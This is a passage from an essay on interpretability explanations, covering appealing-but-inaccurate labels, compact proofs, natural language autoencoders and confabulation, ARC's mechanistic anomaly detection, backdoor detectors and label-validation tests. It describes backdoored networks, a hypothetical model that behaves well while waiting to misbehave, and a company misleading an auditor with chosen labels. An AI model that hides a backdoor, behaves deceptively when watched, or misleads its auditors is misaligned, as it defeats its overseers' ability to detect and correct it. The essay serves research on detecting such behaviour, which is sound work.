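where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The last column of the table assumes that exactly one set is accurate and that accuracy has no effect on appeal.

| Sets of labels to choose from | Expected appeal of the best | Chance that the accurate set wins |
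|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.0 | 25% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 6% |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.1% |

In practice, the sets won't be independent. "Size direction" and "magnitude direction" would appeal to a reader about equally, so a producer gains little by trying both. If the appeal of any two sets has correlation $r$, the expected gain falls to $\sqrt{1-r}\,m_n$. With $r = 0.75$, the best of 1,000 sets is about 1.6 standard deviations above average, which is less than the best of 16 independent sets.

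Appeal may also be correlated with accuracy. If accuracy varies in the same way as appeal and has correlation $\rho$ with it, the expected accuracy of the chosen set is $\rho\, m_n$ standard deviations above average. With $\rho = 0.3$ and 1,000 sets, the chosen labels are about 1.0 standard deviation more accurate than average. But their appeal is 3.2 standard deviations above average, so a reader who treats appeal as a measure of accuracy will be much too confident. With $\rho = -0.3$, the chosen labels are about 1.0 standard deviation less accurate than average.

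The argument therefore holds only if the link between appeal and accuracy is weak or negative. The link is probably positive when readers can compare labels with examples, but it could be negative when the truth is messy and readers prefer something neat. Even if accurate labels tend to be modestly more appealing, that doesn't help much when there are many alternatives. If one set of labels out of 1,000 is accurate and its expected appeal is one standard deviation higher than that of the others, its chance of being the most appealing rises from 0.1% to only about 1.7%.

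Training can go further than picking the best of a fixed batch because it changes the producer, so each new batch starts from what readers liked in the last one. Picking the best of even a million independent sets would give only about 4.9 standard deviations.

### Gross's replies

Filan raised a related worry with Gross. He wants to know whether a model's output is good or only looks good, and it isn't obvious what statement about a large model to prove. Gross replied that the more compact a proof is, the less it matters if someone could game the theorem statement. He would accept a very weak statement, such as that another large model rates the output as safe. It could cover a very broad range of inputs, such as all sequences up to a certain length.

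A brute-force proof of this would be enormous and teach us nothing. A compact one would have to identify the parts of the network that make the judge approve, and Gross hopes that the same parts matter for real safety. A reader of the proof could then find out why the judge approves. Filan suggested that the output might really be good, or that the model might be injecting him with morphine.

Gross added that he mainly worries about things looking good without being good when a lot of optimisation has gone into them. He hopes that a compact proof would reveal the most important ways the model produces its results, so that developers could adjust them with this in mind. Filan objected that any explanation of a very capable model would involve a lot of optimisation. Gross answered that a compact proof about such a model would give us a far better general understanding of optimisers than we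 have now. Filan said this made compact proofs sound so powerful that he was becoming more pessimistic about getting them, and Gross agreed that the pessimism was warranted.

If we could get such proofs, this would be a good reply to the worry about gaming the theorem. Compactness also helps with labels, because with fewer components the producer has fewer names to choose and the auditor has fewer to test. But in the example of the company and the auditor, the proof already identifies the one direction behind the judge's approval, as Gross hopes. The auditor still has to find out whether that direction responds to harm or to wording the judge dislikes, and compactness doesn't help with this because the proof is equally short under either name.

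Filan then imagined training a model to write compact proofs, reading one, and feeling "unenlightened". Gross accepted that this could happen, but said the proof would at least assure us that a short explanation exists. He called the remaining gap "between the language of math and the language of your brain" a translation problem.

He is optimistic about solving the problem if the proof is compact enough. One could separate the account of an idealised network from the bound on how far the real network departs from it. One could also produce explanations at several levels of detail and choose one short enough to follow. He hopes that length is the only deep obstacle, and that people could learn to understand any explanation that fits in their heads. He also mentions that some automated process might translate the proof back into intuition.

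This automated translator would supply labels. If its training rewarded it for making readers feel that they understood, it could learn to choose appealing but inaccurate ones.

### Whether an accurate translation exists

Gross's optimism depends on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) try to state in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Let $C_M$ be the concepts a machine uses and $C_H$ those a person understands. People could learn some of the concepts in $C_M \setminus C_H$, the machine's concepts that they lack. Others might be "alien concepts", which matter to the machine's behaviour but which no explanation could convey to a human.

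The strong version of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence in a certain "explanatory complexity class", though they may need plenty of time, good explanations and memory aids. The weak version claims this only for most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present both as conjectures, without arguing that either is true, and leave the definition of the complexity class to future work.

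If the principle is false, some components have no accurate label that a human could understand, but a producer can still give them appealing ones. Even if the weak version is true, it might not cover what an auditor most needs to know, since a rare but dangerous behaviour might fall outside "most". If the strong version is true, it guarantees only that an accurate translation is possible, not that the producer will offer it or that the reader will recognise it.

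Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the best explanation depends on the reader's existing concepts and goals. A producer therefore has a legitimate reason to word an explanation differently for each reader. Such tailoring also helps persuaders. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, a persuader with several listeners is more effective when each can receive a tailored, private message. A single public translation would be safer, though harder for some people to understand.

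### Grading the translation

Instead of asking readers to approve a translation, one could have a computer grade it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, translate a model's activations into English and back. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector $h$ and describes it in a short text. Another copy, the reconstructor, sees only the text and produces a guess $\hat h$ at the original vector. Training rewards both for reducing the error, and the grade is the fraction of variance explained,

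$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2},$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. No reader's opinion enters the grade. Anthropic used such translations when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and those for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The translations contain real information. In one case, Claude was writing a couplet and the translation suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the translation to be about a mouse, turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. Translating the text into French hardly lowered the score, so there was little sign that the two copies were using a secret code.

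A high score doesn't require the text to be true. On average, deleting true claims lowered the score more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as the score rose.

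They also tested four translators Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the translations' claims contradicted the text the model was reading or were unsupported by it. Yet a language model that saw only the translation could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 96% of the time. In one example, the text gives Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, while the translation has Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but "Gellell" and "Ellzell" look enough like "Grizzell" that they may have helped the reconstructor.

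*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a summer 2026 experiment that trained one translator from honest descriptions and another from deliberately false ones. The two scored nearly the same, 0.70 and 0.68, though only 7.6% and 0.7% of their claims were plausible. One likely reason is that most of the score comes from the last part of the text, which quotes the final word of the input.

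The grade did get rid of useless text. In another run, the experimenters ended every starting description with a sentence about destroying Carthage. Training removed the sentence within 100 rounds, probably because the 150-token limit left no room for words that didn't help.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can identify an activation without being right about what the activation does. They imagine a description that links an activation to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the words are enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation, the claim about softening bad news doesn't affect the score, whether it is true or false. Šekrst and Geld also note that the deletion tests covered only claims about the input, and none about the model's thinking.

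A translator can also score well by quoting the input text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a version that receives activations from 12 consecutive tokens. Its translations copied 11.2 tokens in a row on average, against 2.8 for the standard version. A reconstructor that saw only the last 12 tokens, with no translation, scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for this version. The paper describes this as not yet a major problem, because the translations still did well on other evaluations.

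These error rates are for claims about the input, but a model could internally represent something its input doesn't support. Lek and colleagues improved the grade by rewarding translations for narrowing down which activations are possible, even when this doesn't improve the best single guess. The translations stayed useful, and unsupported claims increased less during training. But the new grade still rewards predicting activations, so it can favour unsupported wording.

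### Compared with an unchecked explanation in prose

Someone who writes an unchecked explanation in prose can invent the facts as well as the names. They can claim perfect accuracy for a network that is right 95% of the time, describe a mechanism it doesn't use, or leave out a part that matters. A proved performance bound prevents them from overstating the accuracy on the inputs it covers. With compact proofs, a false or incomplete account of the mechanism also usually makes the proof longer or the bound weaker. Certificates for replacement networks give less protection, since they only bound an error.

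The producer of a certified explanation can still choose the names of the components, and also the definitions if it writes the specification. But a reader who doubts a name at least knows which component to test, whereas checking a prose explanation may require analysing the network from scratch.

For the network that finds the largest number, the producer can only choose between labels like "size" and "magnitude", and the choice hardly matters. For the company's language model, the certificate establishes how often the judge approves, but the company can still tell the auditor that the direction means "harmful request" when it means "wording the judge dislikes". In judging what the direction means, the auditor is only slightly better off than with unchecked prose, and could be worse off if the word "proved" makes the label more believable.

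## Ways to check labels or do without them

The auditor of the company's language model had to find out whether one direction in the network represents harmful requests or only wording that another model rates poorly. A misleading label would do no harm if nobody had to read it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, therefore wants to give explanations of networks to an algorithm instead of a person.

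### Explanations that nobody reads

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces the idea with a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show over the next hour. We want to know whether the diamond will really stay there or whether someone will tamper with the cameras so that it only appears to. ARC proposes the following steps:

1. Collect cases in which the cameras show the diamond and it really is there.
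2. Find an explanation $\pi$ of why the model predicts this picture in those cases.
3. When the model predicts the same picture in a new case, check whether $\pi$ accounts for the prediction.
4. Raise an alarm if it doesn't.

Suppose $\pi$ traces the steady picture to light reflecting off an arrangement of atoms that doesn't change. If a burglar swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the atoms change, so $\pi$ no longer applies. The algorithm could detect this even if no part of $\pi$ had the label "diamond". ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. It flags an input only when the model handles it in an unusual way, regardless of how odd the input looks.

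ARC doesn't expect to prove such things about large models. It is looking for heuristic explanations, which support good estimates without a proof. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a detector that reports a catastrophe only when three conditions hold at once. If each condition holds for one input in a million and the explanation shows they are independent, catastrophes occur at a rate of about $10^{-18}$. Measuring that rate by running the model on random inputs would take roughly $10^{18}$ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately would take about three million.

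These explanations could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, so ARC needs a way to grade them that doesn't involve reading them. An explanation could cheat by simply containing the answer to the question it will face. ARC prevents this by choosing the question $c$ at random and requiring that

$$\mathbb{E}_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x M_\theta(c,x)\big)^2\Big]\ \le\ \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x\,M_\theta(c,x)\big].$$

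Here $M_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, $x$ is a random input, and $G$ is the algorithm that reads $\pi$ and estimates the network's average output. The estimate must be at least as accurate as the average from running the network $1/\varepsilon^2$ times, and $G$ may take only about as long as those runs. ARC conjectures that every network has a suitable $\pi$ roughly no larger than the network. Appealing names can't improve the result on this test. However, ARC also requires $G$ to be "mechanistic", meaning that it must not rely on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so people still have to judge whether an algorithm qualifies.

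ARC has met this standard only for very simple networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* estimates the average outputs of networks with random weights without running them. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method sometimes matched sampling's accuracy using less than a hundredth of the computation. It relies on the weights being random, and ARC has not yet extended it to trained networks.

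Anomaly detection is further off. An ARC member wrote in a 2026 overview of ARC's research that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it was "mostly on the back burner". Paul Christiano, who announced his return as ARC's director in *Returning to ARC* (2026), gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

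Every explanation has to include some claims without explaining them. It can include the claim that "Obama" often follows "Barack", because that is a fact about the text people write. But if it can also include, without explanation, the claim that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it will miss the deception that ARC wants to catch. David Matolcsi, who had recently left ARC, asked in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) which claims an explanation should be allowed to leave unexplained. At the time, ARC was prepared to accept even "a queen is worth nine pawns" as an unexplained fact about a chess program.

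Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now wants to explain everything a network computes and assume only facts about its data, preferably simple ones. "Obama follows Barack" is simple, while "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model. The answer is principled, but ARC can't test it until it can explain trained networks.

Even a perfect algorithm would need someone to decide which cases are normal. A person has to confirm that the diamond was in the vault in the original cases. For the company's language model, people would have to collect replies that the judge approved and that really were harmless. If they included some harmful replies by mistake, the algorithm would learn to treat whatever produced those replies as normal.

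A new case can also be unusual but harmless. Suppose the burglar tunnels through the floor, which never happened in the original cases, and the guard saves the diamond by filling the tunnel with foam. The diamond is safe for a new reason, so the alarm may go off. An ARC researcher who replied to Matolcsi counted such false alarms among the biggest objections.

Conversely, a model could behave well in all the trusted cases because it is waiting for a chance to misbehave. Its good behaviour and its misbehaviour would then serve the same goal. ARC hopes the two would still have different mechanisms, because the model's honest answers would depend on the facts and its dishonest ones on its strategy. Nobody knows whether an algorithm could reliably distinguish these mechanisms.

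ARC also needs a definition of "catastrophe" before it can estimate how often one will occur. It suggests that developers could build a detector from several copies of a model such as GPT-5, but then "catastrophe" would be a label for what those models flag. The 2026 overview calls the choice of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

### Detectors in use today

Simpler versions of anomaly detection already work on some problems. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tested one on backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a network. For example, an image classifier might output "airplane" whenever a picture contains a small checkerboard pattern.

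They make many small random changes to the network's weights $w$. Each time, they record the network's error $\ell$ on trusted examples $z_1,\dots,z_n$ and how far it has moved from its original answer $\hat y$ to the new input $x$. The score is the average correlation between the two,

$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i;w),\ \ell(x,\hat y;w)\big).$$

A low score suggests that the network handles the new input by a different mechanism. This should expose backdoors, because an attacker has to leave ordinary behaviour intact and so must rely on weight changes that ordinary behaviour doesn't depend on.

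For language models, the method ranked a backdoored input as more suspicious than a normal one at least 98% of the time. It still worked when attackers had disguised the network's activations, a tactic that defeats many other detectors. The method doesn't require anyone to name parts of the network. But what counts as normal depends on the trusted examples, and an alarm doesn't show what is wrong. Keenan and colleagues expect people to investigate flagged cases with interpretability methods, so people may end up using labels at that stage.

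Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) got less consistent results with other detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. They trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob. The detectors learned from easy questions with names from Alice's group and were then tested on whether they could detect use of the faulty rule on hard questions. The detectors did better than chance on average, but none worked across all the models and tasks. With Llama 3.1 8B, many scores on tasks other than arithmetic were close to chance.

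Their experiments also show how accidental features of a trusted set can define what counts as "normal". In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt contained the name "Alice", so a detector could do well by flagging any prompt without it. When the names were varied, detection improved on only one task and often got much worse. In the science questions, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy examples and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones, so a detector could reasonably have flagged "false" as the anomaly.

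### Replacing labels with predicates

If people must read an explanation, its producer can formalise each label as an exact predicate that anyone can test. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) proposes axioms for such tests. The explanation is a program whose steps $h_1, h_2,\dots$ correspond to the network's components $t_1, t_2,\dots$. An analyst supplies a function $\alpha_i$ that translates the activations after component $i$ into the program's symbols, and a function $\gamma_i$ that translates symbols back into activations.

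Let $a$ be the activations that enter component $i$ when the network $t$ reads a random input $x$. Two of the axioms are

$$\Pr\big[\alpha_i(t_i(a))=h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(a))\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

$$\Pr\big[t(x)=t_{>i}\big(\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(a)))\big)\big]\ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

where $t_{>i}$ is the rest of the network. The first requires the program's step to predict what the component does. The second requires the network to give the same answer when the program's step replaces the component. The other two axioms apply the same tests to everything up to step $i$, because small errors can add up. Palumbo and colleagues estimate $\varepsilon$ from test inputs rather than proving a bound for every input.

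They tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "$x_0$ or not $x_1$", and up to five variables. They found that the first layer reads the clauses and the second has 34 important neurons, which respond when the formula is true under particular assignments of true and false to the variables. They described these neurons in two ways. The simpler description lists assignments for each neuron and predicts that the neuron will be active if any of them makes the formula true. The other gives each neuron a decision tree, which can also account for assignments that make the neuron less active. The table shows upper limits on the error rates, at 95% confidence.

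| Description of the 34 neurons | Mispredicts at least one neuron | Changes the network's answer when substituted |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of assignments | 30.9% | 0.29% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.28% |

The decision trees predict the neurons more accurately than the lists do, but the lists reproduce the answers better. An analyst who tested only the answers would choose the lists, even though they describe the inside of the network less accurately.

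The results also depend on the translations. Palumbo and colleagues count a neuron as active above 0.5, but translate "active" back into the number 2. Without this amplification, substituting the decision trees changes up to 24.9% of the answers instead of 1.28%.

Palumbo and colleagues had to make a similar choice when they tested a well-known explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113. The program's intermediate values are continuous, so an analyst has to decide when two of them count as equal. The explanation passes perfectly if values count as equal whenever they have the same effect on the rest of the computation, but if they must agree to one decimal place, it fails on essentially every input for one component. They acknowledge that ignoring differences that don't affect the answer makes the test less able to check the inside of the network.

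They don't try to formalise whether people can understand the program, which they call subjective. The label "clause" is safe in the formula network because the clauses are visible in the input. A predicate for "contains a wheel" is harder to write because nobody can define a wheel in terms of pixels.

Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, borrow such predicates from another network, CLIP. CLIP turns images and phrases into vectors and has learned to put an image close to the phrases that describe it. Mangal and colleagues build a map from an image classifier's activations to CLIP's, and use it to check specifications written in terms of ordinary concepts. For example, one could require that whenever the classifier answers "truck",

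$$\cos\big(r(h),v_{\text{wheels}}\big)>\cos\big(r(h),v_{\text{ears}}\big),$$

where $h$ is the classifier's activation vector, $r$ is the map, and $v$ is CLIP's vector for a phrase.

A proof of this inequality would be about CLIP's representation of wheels, to the extent that the map preserves it. If CLIP had learned to associate "wheels" with roads, a classifier that recognised trucks by the road beneath them could satisfy the inequality. Checking for this would require testing CLIP on images of wheels without roads and roads without wheels. The map also needs testing, because it might fit ordinary images but fail on unusual ones.

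Using CLIP still has an advantage over letting the producer define its own predicates. Many people have used and tested CLIP for other purposes, and its developers didn't design it to make this classifier look good. A definition in a shared mathematics library has the same advantage. But a producer could try "wheels", "tyres" and "a vehicle with wheels" and report whichever phrase worked, so an auditor would want to fix the phrases in advance.

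### Testing labels by what they predict

An auditor can also keep a label in ordinary language and test predictions made from it. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this for neurons in image classifiers. They collect the images that activate a neuron most and use CLIP to find phrases that describe them. An image generator then makes new pictures from each phrase. The label passes if these pictures usually activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of ordinary images do.

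For one neuron, the original images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Generated pictures of curly coats activated it 98% of the time and pictures of beards only 26%. Ji and colleagues conclude that "beards" is probably wrong. That label still has some predictive value, since 26% is far above the 1% expected of ordinary images, and a reader who saw only a few successful predictions might well have accepted it.

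On one standard classifier, their labels passed this test for 86% of the generated pictures, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Part of that lead comes from a verification step that discards below-average labels before the final figure is calculated. Without that step, the figure was 73%, which is a fairer comparison. The method did less well on a classifier for satellite images (75%), partly because the image generator's pictures don't look much like aerial photographs.

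This test can miss a label that is too narrow. Most pictures of curly coats show animals, so a neuron that responds to any furry animal would also pass as a "curly dense coat" neuron. Catching this error requires testing the neuron on pictures that don't fit the label, such as short-haired dogs. What counts as a curly coat also depends on the image generator, much as what counts as a wheel depends on CLIP.

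A high activation rate also doesn't establish that the network uses the neuron for anything. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends that researchers separate what a component represents from whether later components use that information, as neuroscientists do. Ji and colleagues checked this for a few neurons. One responds to cats' eyes, and removing it reduced the network's accuracy mainly on cats and their relatives.

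### A blind matching test

Another way to test labels doesn't need an image generator. A reader sees ten components without their labels, each with a fresh sample of inputs and the component's activations on them, and tries to match them to a list of the ten labels in random order. A reader who guesses will get one right on average.

To find the chance of a higher score, count the orderings of ten labels that leave exactly $k$ in the right place. There are $\binom{10}{k}$ ways to choose those $k$ labels, and the others must all be in the wrong place. If $D_m$ is the number of ways to put $m$ labels all in the wrong place, then

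$$\Pr(\text{at least } 6)=\frac{\binom{10}{6}D_4+\binom{10}{7}D_3+\binom{10}{8}D_2+\binom{10}{10}D_0}{10!}=\frac{1890+240+45+1}{3{,}628{,}800}\approx 0.06\%.$$

Nine is missing from the sum because nobody can get exactly nine right: the last label would have to be right as well.

| Correct matches | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|
| At least 3 | 8.0% |
| At least 4 | 1.9% |
| At least 5 | 0.37% |
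| At least 6 | 0.06% |

A reader who gets six right has almost certainly learned something from the labels. Vague but appealing labels, such as "safety-relevant reasoning", would do badly because they could fit several components.

The producer must fix the labels before anyone chooses the inputs. If it could try 1,000 meaningless sets of labels on the same test, each with an independent 0.06% chance of passing, there would be a 45% chance that at least one passed.

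The difficulty of the test depends on which labels appear together. "Harmful request" is easy to tell from "French text" and "legal citation", so a reader would match it correctly even if the component actually responds to wording the judge dislikes. The auditor should add plausible alternatives to the list and include inputs that fit one label but not another. This takes the same knowledge of harm as before, but the auditor now has to answer only a narrow question about particular inputs.

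### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Checking labels is slow, so it would help to reuse them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* describes a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to say what that algorithm is.

The method creates variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect the behaviour in question. If two networks, A and B, use different algorithms, A's internal representations should be closer to those of its own variants than to B's. If they use the same algorithm, a variant of A should be no closer to A than B is. The score is near 0 when each network is always closer to its own variants than to the other network, and near 1 when neither network is closer to its own variants more than half the time.

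The researchers tried this on 600 small networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They knew which of six algorithms each network used. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs in which one network sorts and the other counts averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects partial similarity.

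They then compared language models on the task of naming the person who receives something. Scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families. If the result is right, researchers could study this behaviour in a Pythia model with 160 million weights and apply what they learn to one with 2.8 billion.

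Someone still has to label the small model correctly, and a mistake there would spread to every model that matches it. The method also relies on earlier work to identify which parts of a network can change without affecting the behaviour. For the language models, that information came from published circuits.

### Publishing how labels were made

A sceptic could argue that formal methods can never validate a label, because causal analysis requires well-defined variables and someone has to define them before the analysis begins. In 2016 the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán illustrated this with the question of whether obesity causes death. The answer depends on how people's weight changes and over what period. Each version is a different causal question, and mathematics can't determine which one the researcher meant.

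The same problem arises when researchers claim that an attention head makes a model truthful. They have to decide what counts as truthful and what it would mean to change only truthfulness. Their experiments can then rule out some hypotheses about the variables they chose, but can't test hypotheses about variables the researchers never considered. Allowing only linear alignment maps doesn't avoid this problem, because people still judge that restriction by whether the results make sense to them.

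Past research gives this argument some support. In 2022, Meng and colleagues traced factual knowledge to particular layers of a language model. A year later, Hase and colleagues found that the tracing results didn't predict which layers were best to edit for changing a fact. The original measurements could be entirely correct without showing "where the fact is stored" in the sense people understood it.

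The sceptic's remedy is more fieldwork. The statistician David Freedman called this "shoe leather" in 1991, with John Snow's study of cholera in London as his model. In 1854 Snow went from door to door to find out which company supplied each household's water. For labels, the equivalent has three parts:

- **Define the label in ordinary language.** A language model then applies the definition to texts, so that anyone with the same model can repeat the measurement. "Helpful" and "helpful without creating legal risk for the company" would be separate variables.
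- **Check the results by hand.** People go through the texts one by one and see whether they agree with the language model. If they don't, they revise the definition.
- **Publish the procedure.** Others need the definition and the record of human checks to dispute a label or improve it. The sceptic considers these more valuable than the code.

Researchers who use unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without labels, still choose the data, how to represent it and what counts as similar. They usually defend those choices by pointing to examples where they already knew what a sensible result would look like. This counts against the objection that unsupervised learning could discover the variables objectively. The reply to a second objection, that the argument would discredit science in general, is that subjective choices are acceptable as long as researchers publish them with the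 mathematics, so that others can find the blind spots.

The sceptic is right about "truthful" and "deception" but wrong about "maximum", because two simple laws settle every case. Formal methods can also refute a label once someone has specified what the label implies. For example, a solver found an input on which Somani's "quote tracking" circuit didn't track quotes.

Checking a random sample of texts by hand can miss rare mistakes. If people check 100 random texts and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the definition is wrong on less than about 3% of texts. But if it is wrong on one text in 1,000, they have about a 90% chance of seeing no mistakes. To find rare but serious mistakes, they would need to search for likely failures instead of sampling at random.

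A published procedure can also show how much choice the producer had. Suppose the company tried 40 definitions of "harmful request" and kept the one that made its model look best. If it reports this, the auditor knows to test that definition on new cases. The auditor could repeat every measurement without learning about the other 39 if the company published only the definition it kept.
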